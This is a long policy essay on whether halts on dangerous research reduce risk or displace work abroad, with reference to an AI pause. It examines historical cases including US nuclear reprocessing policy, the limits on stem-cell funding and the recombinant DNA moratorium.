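The displacement view therefore holds only if both numbers are high or a halt also removes a lot of protection. Those who hold the view seldom estimate either number. Belrose gave figures for chips but none for how many researchers would leave or how much more dangerous their work would become. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong has no estimates either, though he presents it as a brief sketch.

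One of Belrose's assumptions even points towards low leakage. She supposed that AI in countries outside the pause would keep improving at a "steady but somewhat reduced pace". Leakage includes only the work abroad that the pause causes, so if foreign progress slows, net leakage may be negative. Some researchers might still emigrate and some governments might still spend more, but on her assumption these effects would not offset the slowdown. Her case would then depend mostly on weaker safety research and sudden progress after the pause.

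Supporters of the view have a good reply if the danger from AI depends mainly on who builds the first extremely powerful system. Suppose each of the ten laboratories is equally likely to be first, and the chance of disaster is 10% if a careful one is first and 30% if a careless one is. The overall chance is 18%. If the careful laboratories stop, it rises to 30%, even though no work has moved. This loss belongs in B because the halt removed the chance that a careful laboratory would be first. The disaster would probably come later, however, and the halt could still reduce the overall risk if people used the extra time to bring the careless laboratories' risk below 18%.

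Nobody can measure the effects of a pause that has not happened. Belrose admitted that some of her predictions were probably wrong, but thought they were plausible and consistent with how people and governments had behaved. She also put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, since governments do not pause most new technologies. When LessWrong reposted her essay, a reader objected that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who thinks the risk from AI is significant has no reason to accept that burden. The reader thought the decisive question was whether other countries would join a pause.

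## The case that the design of the halt decides

A third view is that whether a halt works depends on who must stop, what they must stop doing, how anyone checks that they have stopped, and what people do in the meantime. A refusal to fund certain experiments and a treaty with inspectors are both government halts, but there is little reason to expect the same result from both.

Herzog and Parson, who come closest to making this case in full, concluded that the right design depends on what a moratorium is for. They found that some moratoria buy time to manage a risk, while others were part of a moral conflict in which opponents wanted a permanent ban but lacked the support to get one. A third group protected a negotiation by stopping acts that would have wrecked it. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, countries kept their existing territorial claims but agreed that nothing they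 did while the treaty was in force would strengthen a claim.

People who propose moratoria often don't explain what good a moratorium would do. Herzog and Parson found 18 proposals for a moratorium on geoengineering, and most gave no such explanation.

### Six features of a halt

To reduce risk, a government has to decide whom the halt binds. Limits on federal money did not stop privately funded stem-cell research in the United States. Even a rule that applies to everyone may in practice restrain only the responsible, as Just Security warned about a moratorium on solar geoengineering. But a funding rule can also influence researchers it does not cover. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson observed that public agencies' decisions persuade many privately funded researchers to follow them.

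A government that controls a chokepoint, such as advanced chips for AI, doesn't have to police every user. *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of a 2006 American law that stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without outlawing online gambling itself. Some gamblers got around it, but a large American market never developed. By contrast, US export controls in the 1990s largely failed to limit the spread of strong encryption, because anyone could copy the code.

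Without verification, some parties may cheat, and honest ones may quit because they suspect others of cheating. Checking is easiest when the work needs large, expensive and visible facilities, which is one of Sandberg's main conditions for a successful ban. Good drafting can also reduce the need for checking. Under the Antarctic Treaty, a new base could no longer support a territorial claim, so countries had less reason to worry about why a rival was building one.

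A halt may define the dangerous work so narrowly that people do nearly the same thing under another description, or so broadly that it stops the research that would make the work safer. Drug laws have done both. Sandberg notes that chemists invented new drugs outside the legal definitions, while scientific research on the banned drugs dropped sharply. In the break-even test, a halt with both faults has a high leakage share and also loses protection.

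Definitions based on purpose are especially hard to apply. Several of the climate proposals would allow research but not work towards a usable system, and give little guidance on how to tell the two apart. A limit on the size of an experiment is easier to check. Parson thinks regulators have most trouble when one name covers many different activities, and lists artificial intelligence among his examples.

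An exit condition guards against a halt that ends before anyone has learned anything, and against one that never ends. Herzog and Parson think the condition must be strict enough for the public to trust the decision that follows. But strict conditions make a halt harder to lift. Just Security predicted that a moratorium on reflecting sunlight would be difficult to undo no matter how carefully it was drafted, because people tend to remember moratoria as stricter than they were.

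Finally, someone needs to complete a task during the halt, such as assessing the risk or writing safety rules. Otherwise the same dispute resumes when the halt ends. Herzog and Parson call a moratorium "only the first step", and they credit the gene-splicing pause of the 1970s with rapid progress on assessment and rules. A task helps much less if the dispute is not about risk. During the moratorium on commercial whaling, a scientific committee repeatedly reported that whalers could hunt some species without endangering them. Opponents of whaling, many of whom thought killing whales was wrong in itself, criticised the committee's methods instead of changing their minds.

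### When to halt

In 1980, the British historian of science David Collingridge described the main difficulty of timing. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". By then firms have invested in the technology, customers have arranged their lives around it, and both will resist a change.

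*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, a 2010 paper, identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. Parson shows that these assumptions hold much better for some technologies than for others. Regulators can foresee harm early when a new machine causes it in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. They have more trouble when the way it causes harm is new. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, were already in large-scale use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer.

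Late control is sometimes possible too. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, but Parson judges its safety record a success. Nuclear plants are few, their operators are technically competent, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. However, he thinks nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons are still poorly controlled.

Scientific research is the opposite case, where people understand the risk very poorly but have strong means of control. The researchers are few, they know one another, and most need public money. Parson's examples include the fear that new particle accelerators near New York and Geneva might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Nobody needed to call a moratorium, because only those two machines could do the experiments and both were still under construction while experts assessed the danger.

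A technology is easiest to halt at the research stage, but a government that acts so early will sometimes stop harmless work. Collingridge therefore preferred decisions that people can correct quickly and easily. His reasoning favors a narrow suspension with a review date over an early permanent ban, because officials can tighten or lift the suspension as they learn more.

Waiting also has a drawback, because by the late stage at which Bostrom would pause AI, developers have investors and customers with a lot to lose. A government could partly avoid this problem by passing the necessary laws and training inspectors early, then using those powers late. Even that may not be enough for technologies that become cheap and easy to copy. Parson pointed to gene-editing kits that cost about $200 and thought governments had to intervene before such tools spread or largely give up on controlling them.

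### Slowing the danger and speeding the protection

A halt only slows things down, so some writers would combine it with faster work on protection. Nielsen (2024) traces the name for this idea, differential technological development, to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest looking at a group of related technologies and asking which should arrive first. Funders and regulators might then delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and advance those that reduce it.

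The protective technologies come in three forms:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks, though Sandberg reports that the military may have set the codes to a row of zeros.
- Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing its source. Cryptographers are developing encryption that a future quantum computer could not break.
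- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces fossil fuels.

Speeding up protective work does not require everyone to agree, which gives it a practical advantage over halting dangerous work. Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is worthwhile. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sandberg and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic helps a protective project. If 20 funders decide independently and each has an 80% chance of wrongly turning it down, the chance that at least one pays for it is still 99%.

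The approach depends on being able to tell which technologies are protective. Soviet censors in the 1960s saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing.

In dual-use work, the protective and dangerous parts may also be the same research. Sandberg mentions vaccines that spread by themselves among the wild animals that carry a disease. Such a vaccine could protect animals that vets would never catch, and stop the disease from reaching people. But to make one, researchers would have to learn how to build a modified virus that keeps spreading, and somebody could use that knowledge to spread something harmful. A halt on all research that helps modified viruses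 spread would stop the vaccine, while an exemption for vaccines would let the most worrying part of the research continue. Sandberg suggests delivering the vaccine without a virus, or preventing the virus from passing on its modifications. Either would be safer, but the vaccine would probably no longer spread by itself, which is what made the idea attractive.

### How the design view could be wrong

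Anyone can call a halt badly designed after it has failed. Herzog and Parson describe the gene-splicing moratorium as highly effective and a later voluntary pause by virus researchers as less so, and they blame the weaker result on a design that favoured the researchers' own interests. But scientists in the field led both pauses, so a critic could have offered the same explanation if the gene-splicing pause had gone badly. Success is also hard to interpret, since Parson accepts that research which went ahead without disaster may have been lucky.

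Governments cannot choose some of these features. No government can create a chokepoint in a technology that people can build cheaply from common parts. Demand also matters. Sandberg thinks bans on human reproductive cloning have succeeded simply because hardly anyone wants it. He also found that none of the bans he examined was watertight.

To make the view testable, its supporters would have to judge a halt's design on the day it begins, before they know the result, and commit themselves to predictions such as these:

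- If the halt binds only grant-holders, private money will pay for much of the halted work in the same country.
- If there is no chokepoint, the work will spread to small sites that officials cannot find.
- If nobody can verify compliance, at least one party will continue in secret, or others will leave because they think it has.
- If the definition is loose, researchers will relabel dangerous projects or officials will stop protective ones.
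- If there is no exit condition, the halt will end when politics changes, whatever anyone has learned about the risk.
- If nobody has a task, the safety rules will be much the same at the end as at the beginning.

The predictions also need numbers, for example that less than a fifth of the work will move within five years if a halt has all six features. It would count against the view if half the work moved despite those features, or if a series of halts that lacked most of them displaced hardly any work.

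The view should also explain outcomes better than the simpler rule that halts last when few people want the technology. The fairest test would compare halts of different designs on technologies in similar demand, but there are few such pairs. Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and Herzog and Parson had twelve cases. The record may therefore show that design matters but not which features matter most.

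### Where the three views part

The disagreement is about five questions. Past halts provide evidence about where work went, what rivals did and how people used the time. The more closely AI resembles the earlier cases, the more that evidence applies to an AI pause.

| Question | Halts reduce risk | Halts displace the work | Design decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work move abroad? | Not much, because few people have the skill and money | Yes, because staff and investors follow the demand | Less if there is a chokepoint |
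| Does it move to people the halt does not bind? | Seldom, because norms influence them too | Yes, and they are often less careful | Yes, if the halt covers only grant-holders |
| Do rivals stop too? | Often, because followers copy leaders | No, they try to get ahead | Only if each can check the others |
| Does anyone use the time well? | Yes, safety methods and rules catch up | No, safety research suffers and progress jumps afterwards | Only if someone has a task and the means to do it |
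| Does AI resemble the earlier cases? | Enough to show that restraint is possible, though AI is probably harder | No, it is more useful and has more developers | In some features but not others |

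## Does the work move abroad? Nuclear reprocessing and stem cells

In the 1970s the United States stopped commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel, and in 2001 it limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. Other countries carried on with both. Their work counts as leakage only if it continued because of the halt, so its continuation alone does not show that halted work moves abroad.

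### From used fuel to plutonium

While a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium. Joule Post's *Can Nuclear Waste Be Recycled* (2026) describes the standard way to recover it. Workers dissolve the used fuel rods in nitric acid and add a solvent that extracts the uranium and plutonium, leaving most of the radioactive waste behind. A factory can then mix the plutonium with leftover uranium to make new fuel for power stations.

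The same plutonium can go into a bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008), a chronology of US policy, notes that the Manhattan Project developed reprocessing to get plutonium for bombs. Used fuel is so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle it, whereas separated plutonium is fairly easy to carry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

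After the war, planners expected uranium to run short. They hoped to build breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume but depend on reprocessing to recover it. In 1956 the US government began encouraging private companies to enter the reprocessing business.

### The American halt

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Congress began work on stricter nuclear export rules, and President Ford's administration carried out a secret study, according to a PBS history of the policy. On 28 October 1976, five days before the presidential election, Ford announced that reprocessing should not go ahead without "sound reason to conclude" that the world could overcome the risk of spreading weapons. On 7 April 1977, President Carter deferred it "indefinitely", dropping Ford's vague condition for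 going ahead.

The decision mainly affected a large unfinished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, which Allied-General Nuclear Services had begun building in 1970. Carter refused it federal money and encouragement. He also vetoed a bill that would have authorised work on a breeder reactor and a reprocessing plant. The Congressional Research Service thinks the veto mattered more than his statement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ended most licence proceedings on plutonium recycling, so even a company using its own money would have struggled to go ahead.

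President Reagan lifted the ban on 8 October 1981. A week later, Allied told the energy secretary in a letter that reprocessing was commercially impracticable. It gave up on the Barnwell plant, which never reprocessed any used fuel.

The American industry was in trouble well before Ford's statement. A plant at West Valley, New York, closed for upgrades in 1972 and never reopened because it could not meet stricter regulations. General Electric abandoned its plant in Illinois the same year. By May 1981 the industry's main lobbying group had acknowledged that commercial reprocessing lost money. Uranium had also turned out to be plentiful, so power companies had little reason to pay for recycled fuel.

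Anyone who wanted to try again also faced the risk that the next president would change the policy. In 1993 President Clinton said that the United States did not encourage the civil use of plutonium. Boise State Public Radio's *These scientists are trying to reuse nuclear fuel to reduce waste* (November 2026) reported that the country still had no commercial recycling of nuclear fuel, 45 years after Reagan had allowed it. The halt itself may therefore have prevented only a few years of work at one unprofitable plant.

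### What France, Britain and Japan did

Carter hoped other countries would follow the American example, but the main ones did not. France kept reprocessing at La Hague in Normandy, for foreign customers as well as its own power stations. Japan started its Tokai plant in 1977, after the Carter administration agreed to let it process fuel from the United States. Britain opened a large new plant, THORP, in 1994 and ran it until 2018.

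*Lipsa unui material radioactiv „rar precum diamantele” amenință noile proiecte nucleare*, an article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relayed a Financial Times report that France's La Hague plant had processed 1,200 tonnes of used fuel in the previous year. A French official estimated that another large plant would cost €40 billion and take at least ten years to build. A government trying to stop commercial reprocessing therefore has few plants to monitor and would have plenty of warning before a new one opened.

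Separated plutonium has accumulated because countries have recovered it faster than they have used it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) counted about 379 tonnes that governments had declared civilian at the end of 2024, up about 5 tonnes in a year. Five countries owned nearly all of it.

| Owner | Tonnes declared civilian, end of 2024 | Change from 2023 |
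|---|---|---|
| Britain | 116.8 | None |
| France | 99.25 | +3.0 |
| Russia | 66.1 | +1.2 |
| United States | 49.4 | +0.4 |
| Japan | 44.4 | −0.1 |

Most of the American plutonium is still in weapon components that the government no longer needs, so it did not come from power stations. Without it, the total is about 330 tonnes, enough for some 41,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each. The true figure is probably higher, because China has not reported its stock since 2016.

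The other major producers did not follow the American example, but these figures are not good evidence of displacement. France had been reprocessing at La Hague since the 1960s, and Britain and Japan had their own reasons to continue. American fuel mostly stayed in the United States. In 1992 a New York utility, the Long Island Power Authority, tried to send slightly used fuel from its closed Shoreham reactor to a French company for reprocessing, but President George H. W. Bush refused permission. A few foreign customers might have used Barnwell if it had opened, and any that went to France or Britain instead would count as leakage, but the leakage share was probably small.

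American reactors have produced about 90,000 tonnes of used fuel since 1950, according to the Energy Department figure that Boise State Public Radio quotes. Used fuel is about 1% plutonium, so this fuel contains roughly 900 tonnes of it, more than twice the world's declared civil stock. Nearly all of that plutonium is still in the used fuel, which is very hard to steal. However, the halt prevented only the separation that companies would otherwise have done, which might have been very little given the economics.

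### Did restraint at home help to stop sales abroad?

A defender of Ford and Carter could say that persuading France mattered less than keeping reprocessing plants out of countries that wanted their first bomb, where the plants were much more dangerous. France and Britain already had nuclear weapons, so more plutonium there would not create a new nuclear power. Washington could hardly ask a country seeking the bomb to give up reprocessing while opening a plant of its own.

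In the mid-1970s, South Korea and Pakistan each arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. South Korea cancelled its order in January 1976, after Washington made clear that the alliance and American help with power reactors were at stake. France withdrew from the Pakistani deal in 1978, also under American pressure.

The Korean case fits the defence poorly. South Korea gave up its plant nine months before Ford announced his policy, when Barnwell was still under construction and the United States officially expected to reprocess. South Korea's dependence on American protection explains the decision better than American restraint at home does. The Pakistani case fits the defence better because France backed out after Carter's announcement. But Washington was putting pressure on both governments anyway, so it's hard to tell whether the halt made a difference.

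Stopping the sale also failed to keep Pakistan from getting the bomb. Pakistan already had a programme to enrich uranium, the other main route to a weapon, and made its first bombs from enriched uranium. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) lists it among the countries still producing both plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Losing the French plant may have delayed Pakistan's plutonium programme, but much of the danger remained because of enrichment. South Korea, by contrast, still has no nuclear weapons.

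According to the history published by PBS, which is critical of Carter, American pressure did change some governments' decisions, but the export law passed during his presidency, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978, was so strict that it greatly reduced American influence over the nuclear trade. The act required other countries to get American consent before reprocessing fuel supplied by the United States. In principle this was a chokepoint, but it worked only while customers could not easily buy fuel elsewhere. Reagan later gave Japan and the countries of Euratom, the European nuclear community, approval for whole programmes instead of making them ask each time.

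Under the break-even test, even a small leakage share could have cancelled the benefit if it had included a plant in a country seeking its first bomb. American diplomacy helped prevent two such plants, though mainly by threatening to withhold things that buyers and sellers wanted. There is little evidence that restraint at home made those threats more effective.

American policy is now moving the other way. In May 2025, when President Trump signed orders to expand nuclear power, his administration ended a programme to dilute and bury surplus weapons plutonium and offered the material to industry instead. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in June 2026 that it was in advanced negotiations with companies to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel. Experts interviewed for *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) said the plan was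 risky. *Two Steps Forward for Nuclear Fuel* (Shanahan, 2026), a republished Breakthrough Institute newsletter from December 2026, described proposed federal nuclear campuses as a move towards recycling used fuel as well.

This change will help test the argument about standing. If American restraint made other governments more willing to give up reprocessing, Washington should now find it harder to deny it to them. Nobody can yet say whether that is happening.

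### The limit on stem-cell money

The stem-cell case has much better data. Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body, which makes them useful for studying disease and perhaps for treating it. Researchers had to destroy human embryos to obtain them. President George W. Bush objected to this on ethical grounds, so the case provides no evidence on whether a halt prevents accidents.

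On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on cell lines that already existed but not on new ones. A cell line is a stock of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* puts the number of eligible lines at 21. Although the policy limited federal funding, it also made grants available to research that had never received them. It placed no restrictions on private or state money. President Obama ended the limit in March 2009.

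Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect through citations. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells from a government report that appeared just before the policy. They then counted the later papers citing this work each year up to 2007, separately for authors in the United States and authors elsewhere.

A fall in the American share could have had other causes, such as the growth of science in Asia, so they compared stem-cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. Both fields had their breakthroughs in 1998 and began largely in the United States, but the policy did not affect RNA interference. Its methods were also so different that stem-cell researchers could not easily switch to it.

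Suppose that before the policy Americans wrote 100 papers in each field for every 100 by foreigners. If they later wrote 90 on RNA interference but only 45 on stem cells for every 100 foreign papers, the stem-cell figure would be half the 90 expected from the comparison field, a shortfall of 50%.

Furman and colleagues found a shortfall of 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002–03. The shortfall shrank to 29% in 2004–07, and in 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Their comparison with ordinary papers from the same journals showed a smaller shortfall but the same pattern of decline and recovery.

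The policy cannot explain all of this. Most papers published in 2001 reported work begun before August, so the large gap that year probably had more to do with uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. The study also found weaker evidence of an American shortfall in 1999, before Bush was elected. That shortfall disappeared in 2000, but it suggests that the two fields were not perfectly matched.

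### How American researchers recovered

Part of the recovery came from other domestic funding. Researchers at the 25 highest-ranked American universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 but recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It had to keep the privately funded work physically separate from federally funded laboratories, which a rich university could afford to do.

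Foreign partners also helped. Papers written entirely by Americans declined the most. Papers Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but showed no effect from the policy after that. An American scientist could leave the restricted part of a project to a colleague in a country with looser rules, without moving abroad.

State governments also provided money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began in 2004, and it probably mattered more later. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that output rose quickly in the states that had started funding the research in 2005 or 2006 and fell in those that never did. By their count, California produced 30% of American papers and Massachusetts 12%.

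Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. In their count of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, the United States had a 34% share, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference. Furman and colleagues, whose findings seem to contradict this, mostly asked a different question. They looked at each year separately and used a broader measure that included any paper citing the early discoveries. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers worldwide in the field's first five years, so a bad start for the United States would hardly affect its total for the whole period.

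American universities' share of company deals also fell and then recovered. In OECD figures on cell therapy, a wider field, it was 15.8% in 1998–2000, 10.3% in 2001–03 and 16.1% in 2004–07. For a few years, companies could apparently find discoveries to license elsewhere.

### Did the missing work go abroad?

The American shortfall does not give the leakage share, because it is measured against other countries' output. Suppose the United States and other countries would each have published 100 papers without the policy. If Americans published 40 fewer and none of that work moved abroad, there would be 60 American papers and 100 foreign ones. If Americans published 25 fewer and all 25 appeared abroad, there would be 75 American papers and 125 foreign ones. The shortfall is 40% in both cases, but the leakage share is zero in the first and 100% in the second.

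To tell these apart, a researcher has to know whether foreign output rose above its expected level. Furman and colleagues estimate that it rose 7% relative to RNA interference in 2002–03, which is not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 40% to a doubling. The study shows that American research fell behind for a time, but its estimate of foreign output is too imprecise to show how much of the missing work went abroad.

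Vakili and colleagues believe some of the stem cell work moved abroad. They point to interviews in China, India and Brazil, where people in the field saw American reluctance as an opportunity. They also report that almost 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors, who came disproportionately from countries with permissive rules. The clearest shift was in making new cell lines, the work the policy targeted. They cite an earlier study by Moon and Cho, which found that the American share of this work fell while the share from permissive countries rose. But less than a tenth of all papers on human embryonic stem cells involved making new lines.

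In the same study, countries such as Germany and Italy, which restricted the research itself and not only its funding, produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem-cell papers. Permissive countries produced 54% and 43%, respectively. The work may have moved from the restrictive countries to the permissive ones, but these shares alone don't establish that.

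But shares have to add up to 100%, so one group's share rises when another group stops publishing. If the restrictive countries had cut their output by about two-thirds and every other country had published as much as before, the permissive countries' share would have risen from 43% to 53%, which is almost exactly the rise that occurred. With RNA interference as the baseline, the permissive countries gained more than this calculation predicts, so some displacement remains possible. Either way, the restrictive countries' share fell far more than the United States' did, which suggests that a law against the work has a stronger effect at home than a limit on public money.

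### What to measure in a new case

Researchers could better judge whether a new halt moves work abroad if they began collecting data before it took effect. They would need a list of the projects, people and equipment in the field, and a comparison field chosen before anyone knew the result. They should count the amount of work in each country as well as each country's share of the total. Papers appear months or years after the work, so grants, job changes and equipment orders would show movement sooner. These may be the only useful signs of movement in secret or commercial work.

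Researchers would also have to link the moves to the halt. A contract signed because the work had become impossible at home is strong evidence, and the attempt to send the Shoreham fuel to France is a rare example of this kind. Evidence is weak if the foreign laboratory was already expanding. Joint projects funded across borders, such as the US-funded virology research in Wuhan, should be counted in the country where the experiments take place.

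Finally, the count should separate the dangerous work from the rest of the field and record the precautions taken wherever that work moves. A total for all stem-cell research would have hidden most of the shift in making new cell lines. One nuclear reprocessing plant in Pakistan could have mattered more than a much larger one in France.

The count of extra projects abroad also has to be fairly precise. Suppose a halt stops 200 dangerous projects and 30 extra ones appear abroad, a leakage share of 0.15. If the halt also removes protection equal to 10% of the original risk, the moved projects would have to be more than six times as dangerous as the stopped ones to make things worse. But if the count could be wrong by 30 in either direction, the leakage share could be anything from zero to 0.3. At 0.3, moved projects only three times as dangerous would cancel the benefit.

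## Does the work move to people the rule does not bind? Recombinant DNA

Halted work can also stay in the country and move to people the rule does not cover. American policy on recombinant DNA in the 1970s is a good test of this, because the federal rules applied only to institutions that took government money, and companies that took none were starting up at the same time.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put a gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium copies when it divides, so the bacterium copies the new gene too.

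Many early experiments used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to give it genes from a tumour virus. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course Mertz attended, urged Berg to stop the experiment. Pollack feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and Mertz gave up the plan.

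In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer on a safer version of the experiment, putting frog DNA into *E. coli*. He chose the frog gene partly because it was less likely to raise safety concerns. Berg heard about the experiment only after it had worked, and was upset that his group had lost the credit for being first.

### The scientists' own pause

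In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The letter asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal genes. Its eleven signatories said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting might mean giving up some worthwhile experiments.

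The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, about 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead with precautions that matched the risk.

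Accounts differ on how long the pause lasted. The letter deferred only certain experiments, and seven months later the Asilomar conference recommended resuming most work. But Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, describes a two-year moratorium on recombinant DNA research that ended with the federal guidelines of 1976.

Other methods improved in the meantime. Researchers at Harvard and Cambridge University found much faster ways to read DNA. At MIT, Har Gobind Khorana's group finished building an artificial gene from chemicals, a project that took 24 postdoctoral researchers nine years. Research moved very quickly once it resumed, as the overhang argument predicts. But Khorana had begun long before the pause, so the pause did not cause all of this progress.

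### Federal guidelines and a city moratorium

The Berg letter and Asilomar were voluntary. State control began on 23 June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced its guidelines. They prohibited some experiments and required containment for the rest. There were four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice.
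- P2 added precautions such as safety cabinets for some operations.
- P3 required air to flow into the laboratory so that microbes would not drift out.
- P4 required airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks and a shower on the way out.

The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

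*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an NIH official, explains that the guidelines were mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber, so no national law extended the guidelines to private companies.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and some of its biologists thought it unsafe. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. On 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. Talbot says the moratorium was for six months, which is closer to how long the city took to decide.

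The council appointed seven residents to a review board. According to Cambridge Day, none of them had experience in biological research, and one was a nun who worked as a nurse. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony and agreed unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

On 7 February 1977 the Cambridge City Council voted 9–0 for *Ordinance No. 874* (1977). It banned any experiment that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. Laboratories had to investigate unusual illnesses among their staff and, as far as they could, check whether the bacteria were living in workers' intestines. A violation could cost $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory. If the NIH relaxed its rules for an experiment, a city committee still had to approve the change. Unlike the federal guidelines, the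 ordinance covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it.

The moratorium itself probably moved little work. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that Harvard biologists had to look for space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York or further away, but they would have needed to do so anyway until Harvard finished its P3 laboratory. Walter Gilbert's Harvard group spent about a year in MIT's P3 laboratory, also in Cambridge, according to *A Scientific Race* (The Harvard Crimson, 1978).

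### The race to make human insulin

In the 1970s people with diabetes used insulin from cattle and pigs. Three American groups tried to make bacteria produce human insulin instead, and the guidelines affected each differently.

Gilbert's group and a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) worked from natural material, turning messenger RNA (the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein) back into DNA that they could put into bacteria. They began with rat insulin, which did not need the P4 containment required for human genes. Nearly all P4 laboratories belonged to military biological warfare centres, and the Cambridge ordinance ruled out P4 work in Gilbert's city.

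Genentech, which Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded in April 1976, paid chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles to build the gene from chemicals. One of them, Keiichi Itakura, had cut the time this took from years to weeks. The federal guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech's researchers needed only minimal precautions.

| Group | Source of the insulin gene | Where it tried to make human insulin | Result |
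|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert at Harvard, with money from Biogen | Natural human material | P4 laboratory at Porton Down, England | Failed after a month |
| Axel Ullrich of UCSF, with money from Eli Lilly | Natural human material | Lilly facility in France, under slightly looser rules | Failed |
| Genentech and City of Hope | Synthetic DNA | California, with minimal precautions | Succeeded on 24 August 1978 |

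In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalled flying to England with "a laboratory in a kit" and renting a car to reach Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. His team changed all their clothes to enter the laboratory and showered on the way in and out. But their material had become contaminated while they were preparing to travel, and by the time they found out, after a good deal of work, they did not have enough time to start again. Ullrich's material also became contaminated on the way to France.

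The guidelines may therefore have deprived both groups of their chance to win the race, since without the rules neither would have had to travel. Yi thinks the race might have ended differently if Asilomar had not happened. Stern gives more weight to Genentech's focus on a single product. He thinks Gilbert could at best have succeeded at about the same time, and would still have been much further from a marketable drug.

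### Did the rules move the work, and did it become more dangerous?

Gilbert and Ullrich took their experiments abroad because of American rules, so this was displacement. The change of method at Genentech is harder to classify. Yi reports that Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, and that Arthur Riggs, Itakura's colleague, later said the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". But the chemists were already interested in synthetic genes. A 1976 article had suggested making insulin this way, and Riggs and Itakura had asked the NIH to fund a similar project on a simpler hormone, somatostatin. Genentech paid for it after the NIH refused. Some of the work would probably have taken place without the guidelines, so that part is not leakage.

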